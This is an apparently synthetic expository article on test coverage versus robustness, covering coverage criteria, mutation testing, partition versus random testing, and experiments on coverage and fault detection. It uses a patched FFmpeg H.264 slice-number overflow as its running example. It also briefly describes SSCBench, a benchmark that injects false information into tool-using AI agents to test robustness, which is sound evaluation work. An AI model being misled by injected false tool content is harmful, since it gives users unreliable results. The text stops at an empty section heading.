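# Test coverage and robustness in software and learned systems

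## What coverage measures and what robustness requires

Test coverage measures the share of a system's elements, such as program statements or decision outcomes, that a set of tests exercises. Robustness is the degree to which the system itself keeps working correctly under invalid, unusual, hostile or degraded conditions. High coverage is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a test can run a piece of code many times without showing whether the code works. Engineers still often treat high coverage as a sign of robustness, and for some aircraft software, meeting a coverage target is part of getting approval.

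FFmpeg, an open-source library that encodes and decodes video, is a good example. Nearly every major service that handles video relies on it, and testers have examined it heavily for years. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the line in question five million times without catching the problem. That figure is Anthropic's own, and the announcement does not explain the count. There is less doubt about the vulnerability itself, because FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for working patches (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

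Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the mechanism in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice is a run of 16-by-16-pixel squares called macroblocks. When the decoder smooths the edges of a macroblock, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring macroblock, but only if both belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock position. The table's entries have 16 bits and cannot exceed 65,535, while the slice counter has 32 bits and the program sets no limit on it. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 to mark positions that don't yet belong to a slice.

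Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never comes near the marker. But a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535, the same value as the marker. When the decoder handles a macroblock of that slice at the edge of the frame, it compares the slice's number with the padding entry next to it. The two match, so the decoder treats a nonexistent neighbour as real, writes outside its memory and crashes. The marker dates from 2003 but was harmless until a 2010 rewrite of the code made it a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the vulnerability critical and think a working attack would be hard to build. A later analysis of the compiled program by tosanjay, largely the output of an automated tool, found the same pattern and no upper bound on the slice number, but did not include running a file that triggers the crash.

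### From a fault to a noticed failure

Software testers use three words for what ordinary speech calls a bug. A fault is a defect in the code, an error is an incorrect internal state that the fault produces when it runs, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside. Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, a set of course slides that follows a textbook by Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt, gives four conditions that have to hold before anyone observes a failure:

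1. The test reaches the fault, meaning that it executes the faulty code. In FFmpeg this happened five million times, if Anthropic's count is right.
2. The faulty code corrupts the program's state. Here that takes a slice number of 65,535; with any other number the comparison gives the right answer.
3. The corruption carries through to an output or to the final state. In FFmpeg it becomes a write outside the program's memory.
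4. An oracle notices. An oracle is whatever decides whether an observed result is correct, such as an assertion in the test, a crash detector or a second program that computes the same thing.

The slides illustrate the chain with a function that should count the zeros in a list. In Python it looks like this:

```
def num_zero(arr):
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, len(arr)):   # fault: should start at 0
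        if arr[i] == 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The function should count the zeros in a list, but its loop starts at the wrong index and skips the first entry. On [4, 6, 0] it still returns the correct answer, 1, and this test runs every line and takes both branches of the `if`. On [0, 4, 6] it returns 0 instead of 1. This second test never runs `count += 1`, because the only zero is in the skipped entry. The test that exposes the fault therefore has lower coverage than the one that misses it.

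*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) measures how often real tests reach a fault and still pass. Defects4J is a collection of 395 real faults from six Java libraries, each with its fix and a test suite. The researchers added two checks to the faulty programs, one to record whether a test reached the fault and one to record whether the fault corrupted the program's state. (A few faults needed no checks, since any test that reaches them fails.) Of the test runs that reached a fault, 56,274 did not corrupt the state, 35,466 corrupted it but still passed, and 930, or about 1%, failed and so revealed the fault.

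That percentage is heavily influenced by one library, Closure, which supplies most of the runs and whose tests each run 734 methods on average. Without Closure, the share rises to about 6%. The perc​entage is also based on individual test runs, and a suite needs only one failing test to expose a fault. Still, reaching the fault was plainly easier than exposing it.

Corrupted values often disappear before they reach the output because programs discard information. Abou Assi and colleagues use a ratio that Jeffrey Voas and Keith Miller devised, the number of possible inputs to an operation divided by the number of possible outputs. An operation that turns five possible values into two has a ratio of 2.5, and a wrong input will often produce the same result as the right one. Comparisons and remainders routinely do this. Consistent with this explanation, runs that corrupted the state but passed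 had, on average, a longer path from fault to output than runs that failed, with more such operations along it. Passing by luck was also more common among tests that exercise large parts of a program than among tests of a few methods.

The fourth step depends on the tester. Someone who fuzzes a video decoder feeds it generated files and watches for crashes, so the oracle is a crash detector. Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory accesses, and had seen no false alarms from it in FFmpeg. It is an excellent oracle for memory errors, but it cannot detect that a decoder is producing the wrong colors. A test that calls a function and ignores the result also raises coverage as much as one that checks the result carefully, because coverage does not depend on the oracle. Batchelder makes the same complaint in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, that no tool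 will report when tests fail to check the important things about the results.

### The coverage criteria

Code coverage measures the first of the four steps, and its criteria differ in how finely they divide the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains these criteria for engineers who have to satisfy DO-178B, the guidance that developers of airborne software followed to get approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

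Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that the tests run at least once. The tutorial shows its weakness with two lines of code, here in Python:

```
if x > 1 and y == 0: z = z / x
if z == 2 or y > 1:  z = z + 1
```

One test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every line of the program. If the programmer had typed `or` instead of `and` in the first line, the test would give the same result and still pass.

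Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests take at least once, so full coverage requires a test that makes each `if` condition true and a test that makes it false. (Hayhurst and colleagues call this decision coverage, and they also count logical expressions outside any `if`.) For the decision "A or B", a test with A true and B false and a test with both false produce both outcomes. Because B is false in both tests, they would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to include B.

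Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that gap. It requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome while the other conditions are held fixed. DO-178B requires it only for level A, the most critical software. For the decision "A and (B or C)", four tests are enough: TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, where the letters give the values of A, B and C in order, T for true and F for false. TTF and FTF differ only in A, TTF and TFF only in B, and TFF and TFT only in C. In each pair, the decision is true for one test and false for the other.

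Three conditions have eight combinations, so MC/DC lets the tester skip half of them. The reduction grows quickly with the number of inputs, because a decision with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five airborne systems, all level A. Of some 20,000 expressions, about four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

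Tests that skip some combinations can miss bugs. In the small example, suppose the programmer wrote an exclusive or (xor), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, where the specification has an ordinary "or".

| A, B, C | A and (B or C) | A and (B xor C) |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true |
| FTF | false | false |
| TFF | false | false |
| TFT | true | true |
| TTT (not among the four tests) | true | false |

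All four tests pass on the wrong program. Sixteen logical functions agree on those four rows, since each of the other four rows can be true or false, and only one of the 16 is right. Most of the other 15 are unlikely mistakes, but the exclusive or is a plausible one. MC/DC requires a little more than reaching the code, because a condition has to affect its decision, but it does not require the decision to affect anything that an oracle checks.

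### Missing code, and faults planted on purpose

All these criteria take their list from the code that exists. Here is a function that has a fault because of something it lacks:

```
def mean(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose a function computes the mean of a list in a single statement that divides the sum by the length. One test, that the mean of [2, 4, 6] is 4, runs that statement. The test also satisfies branch coverage and MC/DC, because the function contains no decisions. But the function divides by zero when the list is empty. The fault is a missing line to handle that case, and no coverage tool can report a missing line as uncovered.

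*Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) applies its title phrase to code, designs and requirements. Google Testing Blog's *TotT* (2008) gives an example in which a function can return a fatal error, a recoverable error or success, and the code that calls it treats everything except the fatal error as success. Two tests, one for the fatal error and one for success, reach 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, exposes the fault but leaves coverage unchanged. Coverage also stayed the same when elharo, in *Code Coverage Has a Blind Spot*, added two tests that pass null (no value) to a public method. The report showed 7,070 lines hit and 865 missed both before and after.

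The aviation guidance partly guards against this by having engineers write tests from the requirements and only then measure how much code those tests ran. If a requirement specifies the mean of an empty list, a test of that requirement will find the fault. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that tests written from the code cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented. Whoever writes them is also apt to take whatever the code outputs as the expected result. If the requirements also omit the empty list, neither kind of test will find the fault.

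Mutation score is a stricter measure of a test suite than coverage. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small artificial fault, such as a plus in place of a minus, and runs the tests on every copy. A copy counts as detected if at least one test passes on the original program but fails on the copy. The score is the fraction of copies detected. To detect a copy, a test has to get through all four steps.

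Mutation testing of `mean`, which divides the sum of a list by its length, might use four altered versions: one multiplies instead of dividing, one subtracts, one adds, and one returns the sum without dividing. If the only test checks that the mean of [5] is 5, it detects the subtracting version, which returns 4, and the adding version, which returns 6. The other two return 5 and pass, so the score is 2 out of 4, although coverage is 100%. Replacing the test with one that uses [2, 4, 6] raises the score to 4 out of 4. The function still crashes on an empty list, but neither measure reveals the missing check because both are based only on existing code.

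Some alterations don't change what a program does. For example, a function that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same answers whether it compares them with > or with ≥. No test can detect such an altered copy, so even a perfect suite scores below 100% unless someone excludes these copies from the denominator.

### What robustness asks for

For ordinary programs, the conditions that matter for robustness are roughly invalid input (an empty list, a damaged file), stress (too many requests, too little memory) and the failure of a component the program relies on (a full disk, a lost message, a crashed process). Under these conditions, a program that works correctly seldom produces its usual result. For example, a robust decoder rejects a damaged file and goes on to the next one.

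A coverage figure has a finite list for its denominator. Nobody can write the corresponding list for robustness, so a claim about robustness has to say which conditions it concerns. One way is to state a probability distribution over inputs. If p(x) is the probability of input x, and f(x) is 1 when x causes a failure and 0 otherwise, then the failure rate is

$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x).$$

For the H.264 fault, θ is practically zero when p describes the video that people ordinarily watch. It is 1 when p describes an attacker who always sends a file containing the 65,536-slice frame. The code and the fault are the same in both cases, so a measure of only which lines the tests ran cannot distinguish the two cases.

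A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters fitted to examples, and its robustness is the degree to which it stays correct when inputs differ from those examples. Inputs may shift, as when a hospital replaces the scanner that produced the training images. They may also be corrupted by noise, blur or a dead sensor, or be hostile, meaning that someone has altered them deliberately to cause a mistake. Code coverage is of little use here because a typical image classifier applies the same multiplications and additions to every picture, so a single picture runs nearly all the code. Researchers have proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. An oracle, the means of judging whether an output is correct, is also harder to obtain because no specification defines what a photograph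 of a cat looks like, so testers usually rely on labels that people supplied.

Testers can look for failures with scenario suites, random testing or fuzzing. A scenario suite is a fixed set of test situations that people write, each with an expected result. It includes only situations its authors thought of, but it gives a fast, repeatable check that old behaviour still holds. Random testing samples inputs from a stated distribution. If that distribution matches real use, the share of failing runs estimates the failure rate θ. Fuzzing automatically runs a program on a very large number of generated or altered inputs and checks for crashes or other violations. It needs no expected result for each input, and many fuzzers use coverage to choose which inputs to alter next.

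Property-based testing checks a general property on many generated inputs. For `mean`, the property might be that the result lies between the smallest and largest entries, and a generator that includes the empty list would trigger the missing case. Fault injection deliberately causes errors, such as a crashed process or a lost message, to see how the system responds. It exercises recovery code that almost never runs in normal operation. In adversarial testing, a person or an algorithm searches for failures and adapts to the system under test. The results depend on the skill and effort of the search, and the number of failures found does not indicate how often users will encounter one.

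These methods can also waste tests. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark that injects false information into the work of AI agents that use software tools, admits a fault only if some legitimate course of action would show the model evidence against the false claim before the model first uses it. Without this condition, an agent could fail because it had no way to know the claim was false, and the failure would be weak evidence about its robustness.

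### Where coverage helps

Coverage identifies the statements that no test ran, and the suite could not have caught any fault in those statements. Running a statement does not guarantee that a test will catch its faults, but experimenters have measured how closely higher coverage is associated with better fault detection.

The Google Testing Blog recommends writing the most comprehensive tests you can without thinking about coverage, then looking at what they missed, adding tests for the missed cases, and repeating until further tests are not worth the effort. In aviation, if the tests cover every written requirement and some code still has not run, then either the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for, which could itself be a hazard on an aircraft. Hayhurst and colleagues want engineers to find out which it is before they add a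 test, and to write any new test from a requirement. A test written from the code just to make the line run would bring coverage up to 100% without showing why the earlier tests had missed that line.

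## Mathematical comparisons of coverage-based and random testing

A coverage criterion sorts a program's possible inputs into groups and requires at least one test from each. For branch coverage, one group might contain all inputs that make an `if` condition true, and another all inputs that make it false. Researchers call this partition testing. Random testing ignores the groups and picks inputs by chance. Since both are rules for choosing inputs, we can use elementary probability to calculate how likely each is to find a failure.

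The simplest version of the mathematics assumes that no input belongs to two groups. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997) note in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* that this is true of path coverage, where each group contains the inputs that follow one route through the program. It is usually false of branch coverage, because one input takes many branches. A tester can split overlapping groups into pieces that don't overlap and apply the mathematics to those, but the pieces no longer correspond to single branches.

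### The two formulas

Let θ be the failure rate when every input is equally likely. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

Now suppose there are k groups, that a share θᵢ of the inputs in group i fail, and that the tester picks one input at random from each group. Then

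$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\theta_i).$$

Take a program with 1,000 possible inputs, 10 of which fail, and a budget of ten tests. The result depends heavily on where the group boundaries fall:

| How the tester chooses ten inputs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 9.6% |
| One from each of ten groups of 100, with one failing input in every group | 9.6% |
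| One from each of ten groups of 100, with all the failing inputs in one group | 10% |
| One from a group of 991 that contains all the failing inputs, and one from each of nine single-input groups | 1% |
| One from a group that consists of exactly the ten failing inputs, and one from each of nine groups of 110 | 100% |

All four groupings reach full coverage with the same number of tests on the same program. When one group contains 991 inputs, nine of the ten tests go to single inputs that work, leaving one test for the other 991. Drawing up the grouping that always succeeds requires already knowing which inputs fail.

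### How much grouping helps in simulations

In a classic 1979 textbook, Glenford Myers called random testing "probably the poorest" way of choosing tests. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, checked this claim with simulated programs. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 groups and gave each group a 2% chance of having a failure rate above 98%. All other groups had failure rates below 4.9%. Random testing did about as well as partition testing, which takes tests from every group, and 32 random tests matched 25 partition tests, one per group. This was despite a setup that seems to favour partition testing, since a single test from a group with a high failure rate is almost certain to fail. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

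Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, doubted this result and reran the simulation with other settings. In the original case with 25 groups, partition testing found a failure 75% of the time and random testing 66%. They varied the share of bad groups, the number of groups and how uniform each group was. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

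Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged two problems with their simulation. The simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software, and the simulation assumed no link between how often a group fails and how rarely random inputs land in it. When they made the failure-prone groups harder to hit by chance, the gap widened, in one case to 71% against 48%. They also simulated programs with low overall failure rates and 24 groups that random tests seldom reached. Partition testing was clearly better if each of those groups had at least a 1% chance of consisting entirely of failing inputs, but random testing was significantly better if the chance was 0.1%.

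Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing gains only by putting more tests where failures are likely, and that dividing up the inputs for the sake of completeness gains little. They proposed "suspicion testing", which, unlike a coverage criterion, concentrates tests on code that has failed before, changed late in the design, was written by the least experienced programmer, or makes its designer uneasy.

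*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) rejects some earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient and recommends choosing tests with methods from the design of experiments. The simulations depend on invented failure rates, so they can't establish how real groups of inputs behave.

### When grouping is sure not to do worse

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) used proofs instead of simulations. One result is that if all groups have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

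The proof for one test per group assumes k groups of equal size. The average of the θᵢ is then θ, so the average of the factors 1 − θᵢ is 1 − θ. A product of k non-negative numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so the product of the factors is at most (1 − θ)ᵏ, which is the chance that k random tests all pass. The two methods are equally likely to find a failure when the failing inputs are spread evenly across the groups, as in the table's second row. Otherwise, partition testing is more likely to find one.

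Groups of equal size are rare in practice. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) presents a more general theorem that Chen and Yu had proved earlier. Partition testing is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing on every program if and only if the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size. Ordinary coverage does not meet this condition, because one test is enough to cover a group of any size.

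The condition can also require many tests. With one group of 991 inputs and nine groups of one input each, exact proportionality requires 991 tests in the large group for every test in a small one. Simeon Ntafos objected that such numbers make the strategy unrealistic. Chen and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed adding tests to reach exact proportionality, and they recommend an approximation. The tester puts one test in each group and then adds tests one at a time, always to the group with the smallest share of its inputs tested. With 100 tests, this procedure puts 91 in the group of 991, and the chance of finding a failure is 60%, against 63% for random testing. The approximation loses the guarantee that exact proportionality provides, but it avoids most of the drop below random testing.

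Proportional testing is a cautious choice but often not the best. A tester who knows that a small group of inputs is likely to fail should give it more than its proportional share of tests. When the tester knows nothing and divides the inputs into equal groups with one test each, the gain over random testing tends to be small. Chen and colleagues report an average gain of about 7.5% in an experiment on published programs with planted errors.

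### Why a stricter criterion can find less

One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. MC/DC subsumes branch coverage, and branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that a criterion does not necessarily find more faults than one it subsumes.

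A two-line program is enough to see why:

```
if x > 100:
    y = f(x)
```

Suppose a program takes a whole number x from 1 to 1,000. Its first line checks whether x is above 100, and its second line runs only if it is. The program fails on 10 of the 900 values above 100. A tester picks one input at random for each item the coverage criterion requires. Statement coverage requires a test for each line. All 1,000 inputs run the first line and 900 run the second, so the chance of finding a failure is 1 − (990/1,000)(890/900), or 2.1%. Branch coverage requires a test for each outcome of the condition. One test comes from the 900 inputs that make the condition true and the other from the 100 that make it false, where nothing fails, so the chance is 10/900, or 1.1%. Branch coverage is stricter, but in this example it is about half as likely to expose the fault with the same number of tests.

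The result depends on how the tester uses the criterion. The survey *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) describes one use as a stopping rule, which determines when testing ends. If the tester draws random inputs until the criterion is satisfied, the stricter criterion never ends testing sooner, so the tester finds at least as many failures with it. In the two-line program, statement coverage stops after 1.1 tests on average and finds a failure 1.1% of the time, while branch coverage stops after about 10 tests and finds one 9.2% of the time. But ten random tests with no criterion would find one 9.6% of the time. Branch coverage did better than statement coverage here because it required more tests.

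### Counting the cost of each test

All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but choosing a test by analysing the program takes time that a random tester could spend running more tests. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) calculates how much time a systematic method can spend on analysis before it becomes less efficient than random testing.

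They gave the systematic method every other advantage. The inputs fall into groups in which either every input fails or none does, and the method never tests the same group twice. A random test costs one unit of time and a systematic test costs c units. Progress is the share x of all inputs that lie in groups with at least one test. (Böhme and Paul call x the degree of confidence, but it differs from the statistical confidence in the next subsection.)

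With 100 equal groups and c = 2, the systematic method has covered 40% of the inputs after 80 units of time, while random testing has covered 55%. Random testing then slows down because more of its tests land in groups it has already covered. Both methods reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic method is ahead from then on.

For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on the cost at which the systematic method can still reach x first:

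$$c_0 \lesssim \frac{1}{ex-ex^2},$$

where e is about 2.718. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is 90% of the inputs, a systematic test must take less than about 41 milliseconds. The limit is generous. For 99% it allows a systematic test to cost 37 times as much as a random one, but in the simulations the true break-even point was never above 7. Real coverage tools also lack such perfect groups, so Böhme and Paul expect them to lose their advantage at lower costs still.

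Systematic testing can be the better choice when the goal is to find as many faults as possible. In simulations with a few huge groups of inputs and very many tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 faults in 10,000 tests. Systematic testing would find at least as many faults in the same total time, even if each of its tests took up to 100 times as long. The FFmpeg fault is in one of these tiny groups. The time needed to check results also matters, because both methods add it to every test. If a person needs five minutes to check each output, one minute of analysis makes a systematic test only 1.2 times as long as a random one (c = 1.2), and there is little reason to prefer random tests.

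### What a run of passing tests can establish

Random testing has an advantage that doesn't depend on finding anything. If n independent random tests all pass, they put a limit on the failure rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of θ at which n passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05, \qquad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The limit is about 1% after 300 passes and about 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 grows slowly as the required confidence rises, reaching 4.6 at 99%. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million passes.

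A suite built for coverage gives no such limit in general. Chen and colleagues explain why using a quantity ρ from earlier work by Nair and others. It is the failure rate at which random testing would be just as likely to find a failure as the partition tests are. When the partition tests pass, they put an upper limit on ρ, which can be far below the program's actual failure rate θ. With one group of 991 inputs and nine groups of one input each, ρ is about 0.1% although the program fails on 1% of its inputs. Applying the 3/n rule to those tests could understate the failure rate tenfold. If the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size, ρ is never below θ and the limit holds.

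The 3/n rule limits the failure rate only for inputs that arrive with the same probabilities as the tests. Chen and colleagues note that this is hard to ensure because developers of a new product often don't know how people will use it, usage changes, and different users have different habits. Even three million passes on ordinary videos would put no limit on FFmpeg's failure rate for an attacker's files.

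The rule also needs a reliable oracle. If the oracle detects only a fraction q of failures, then n apparent passes limit qθ to 3/n, so the limit on θ rises to 3/(qn). With a crash detector that detects one failure in ten, the limit is ten times as high. Hamlet and Taylor regard the shortage of automatic oracles as the main obstacle to random testing on this scale. Some programs are easy to check, such as an encoder and decoder that together should return the original input, but most have no such test.

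### Very low failure rates

The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate to be demonstrated, which makes testing infeasible for the most critical software. The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft function fails at most once in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

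Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argues that no statistical method avoids this problem. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliability will improve as developers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that these models still require excessive testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

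Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure rates of separately written versions to establish a low rate for the whole system, because this assumes that the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, so that it gives a wrong answer only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 10,000 runs, a rate that 30,000 passing tests per version would be enough to support, independence would imply about three system failures in 100 million runs. Confirming that joint rate without assuming independence would take about 100 million runs in which no two versions failed together.

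## Controlled experiments on coverage and fault detection

The formulas for partition and random testing use the failure rate of each group of inputs, which nobody knows for a real program. Experimenters therefore measure the link between coverage and fault detection directly. They take a program with known faults, build many test suites for it, and record each suite's coverage and the share of the faults it detects. Then they calculate how strongly the two correlate.

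Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, set out what controlled experiments would have to show before anyone could use coverage in place of fault detection. Their "Strong Coverage Hypothesis" is that, for realistic programs, test suites and faults, coverage has at least a moderate correlation with fault detection, and that this correlation is not explained by something simpler, such as the number of tests. A proper check would need many kinds of program, suites made in many different ways, and large sets of real faults, and none of the experiments below has all three.

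Many of the results are values of Kendall's τ, which is calculated over every possible pair of suites. It is the share of pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also detects more faults, minus the share in which it doesn't. It runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when coverage and fault detection are unrelated. With a τ of 0.3, 65% of pairs agree and 35% disagree. Groce and colleagues point out that the suite with higher coverage is then about twice as likely to detect more faults as to detect fewer.

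### 31,000 suites from five Java programs

Early experiments mostly used small programs. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, reviewed twelve previous studies and found that all but the most recent ones used programs of 5,905 lines or fewer. Eight of the twelve reported some correlation between coverage and effectiveness that did not depend on suite size. The reported strength of this correlation varied, and in some studies it appeared only at very high coverage.

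Inozemtseva and Holmes used five open-source Java programs with between 628 and 7,947 tests each. They randomly drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests from each program's own tests, then 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites. They measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, a relative of MC/DC that requires every combination of the conditions in a decision.

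Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants, the small artificial changes behind the mutation score, as faults. With tens of thousands of mutants, they could not feasibly pick out by hand the ones that behave exactly like the original program, so they discarded every mutant that a program's full test suite failed to detect. This removed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, and a better suite might well have caught some of them.

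Each suite received two scores. The raw score is the share of all remaining mutants that the suite detects, while the normalised score counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs. Suppose suite A runs the code containing 50% of the mutants and detects 80% of those, while suite B runs the code containing 60% and detects 70% of those. B has the higher raw score, 42% against 40%, although A is more thorough in checking the code it runs.

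With suites of all sizes thrown together, statement coverage had these correlations with effectiveness:

| Program | Lines of Java | Tests | τ, raw score | τ, normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 283,845 | 1,415 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure | 724,089 | 7,947 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 178,018 | 628 | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 125,659 | 1,764 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 80,462 | 3,857 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

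HSQLDB, a database, is the exception. Its high-coverage suites contained tests that run a lot of code but detect few of the mutants in it. It is also odd that the full suite detects 99.6% of the mutants though it runs only 27% of the program's statements. This is possible only if nearly all the mutants were in code the suite runs.

Next, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, and every correlation fell. Coverage generally had a low correlation (below 0.4) with the normalised scores and a moderate one (0.4 to 0.7) with the raw scores. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, τ dropped from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. The correlation remained strongest for Apache POI, where τ for the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still high enough to be useful.

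The choice of coverage criterion hardly mattered. Across all the suites, τ between any two of the three kinds of coverage was at least 0.91, so a suite that ranked high on one ranked high on the others.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a quality target. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data give little support for this suggestion, because Level A software needs full MC/DC, whereas the complete suites of the five programs reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, and the random subsets could not reach more. They acknowledge that they could have missed a relationship that appears only at very high coverage, though they doubt it would help most developers.

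### How suite size inflates the correlation

A suite of 1,000 tests runs more code than a suite of 3, and it also detects more mutants. If an experiment mixes suites of different sizes, coverage and detection will rise together even if higher coverage doesn't predict better detection among suites of the same size.

Differences in suite size alone can produce a very high correlation between coverage and fault detection. For Joda Time, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 suites in each of seven sizes, so about 86% of all pairs consist of suites of different sizes. Suppose that every larger suite beats every smaller one on both coverage and detection, but that the two measures are unrelated among suites of equal size. Coverage and detection then rank the suites in the same order in every pair of different sizes. Among the other 14% of pairs, agreements and disagreements cancel out, so Kendall's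 τ is about 0.86. The measured values were 0.80 to 0.85 with the sizes mixed and about zero with the size fixed, so Joda Time's high correlation could be almost entirely an effect of size.

Rahul Gopinath and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 study presented at the same conference. They used the existing test suite of each of some 250 Java projects instead of sampling many suites from a few projects. Coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection across projects, and adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes caution that this may be because coverage was already in the model. When two explanatory variables overlap heavily, the one added second seems to contribute little.

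### The case against fixing suite size

Holmes and Gopinath later worked together on a paper about the disagreement. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argue that experimenters should not hold suite size fixed at all. (The first author is Yiqun Chen, not the Chen of the proportional sampling theorem.)

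They object partly because fixed-size random suites don't resemble the suites developers write. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, expose a bug or raise coverage, and the number of tests is a consequence rather than a goal. The number is also somewhat arbitrary, because a developer can merge many tests into one or split one into many without changing what they check. When developers wrote tests to expose a bug, they were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one.

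If the correlation between coverage and fault detection falls when test suite size is held fixed, size may be driving both. The drop is equally consistent with a developer aiming for coverage and writing more tests to get it, with those tests then finding more faults. In that case, coverage improves detection partly by increasing size, and holding size fixed removes some of the effect the experimenter wanted to measure. Developers who care about testing could also write more tests, cover more code and catch more faults without any of these causing the others.

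I&H's design and the objection to it partly concern different decisions. Someone choosing between two suites of equal size needs the fixed-size correlation, which was close to useless for programs like Joda Time. For someone deciding whether to spend another week raising coverage, a fixed-size comparison leaves out most of the benefit, because the work would also make the suite larger.

Chen and colleagues propose a different comparison, between suites built to increase coverage or mutant detection and purely random suites of the same size. They used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of Java faults with fixes and tests, and the developers' own tests. For each fault, they built coverage-based suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that ran some code no earlier test had run. They built mutant-based suites the same way, keeping only tests that detected a mutant no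 earlier test had detected. They compared these suites with the random ones at each step and repeated the whole procedure 100 times per fault.

Choosing tests by coverage and choosing them by mutants both detected more faults than random selection. Until coverage was complete, choosing by coverage detected at least as many faults as choosing by mutants. After that, coverage can't guide the choice of further tests, but many mutants remain undetected. The most effective procedure was to select by coverage first and then switch to mutants.

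They also ran the procedure in reverse, starting with a suite that detected a fault and removing tests while keeping either its coverage or its mutation score constant. Most suites that kept their mutation score still detected the fault, but those that kept only their coverage lost a substantial part of their ability to detect it. Removing tests that add no coverage can therefore leave a fault undetected.

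These results are more favourable to coverage than the 2014 ones, but Chen and colleagues selected from tests that developers had already written, with expected results. Someone writing a new test to reach an unexecuted line also has to work out what the line should do.

### Whether mutants can stand in for real faults

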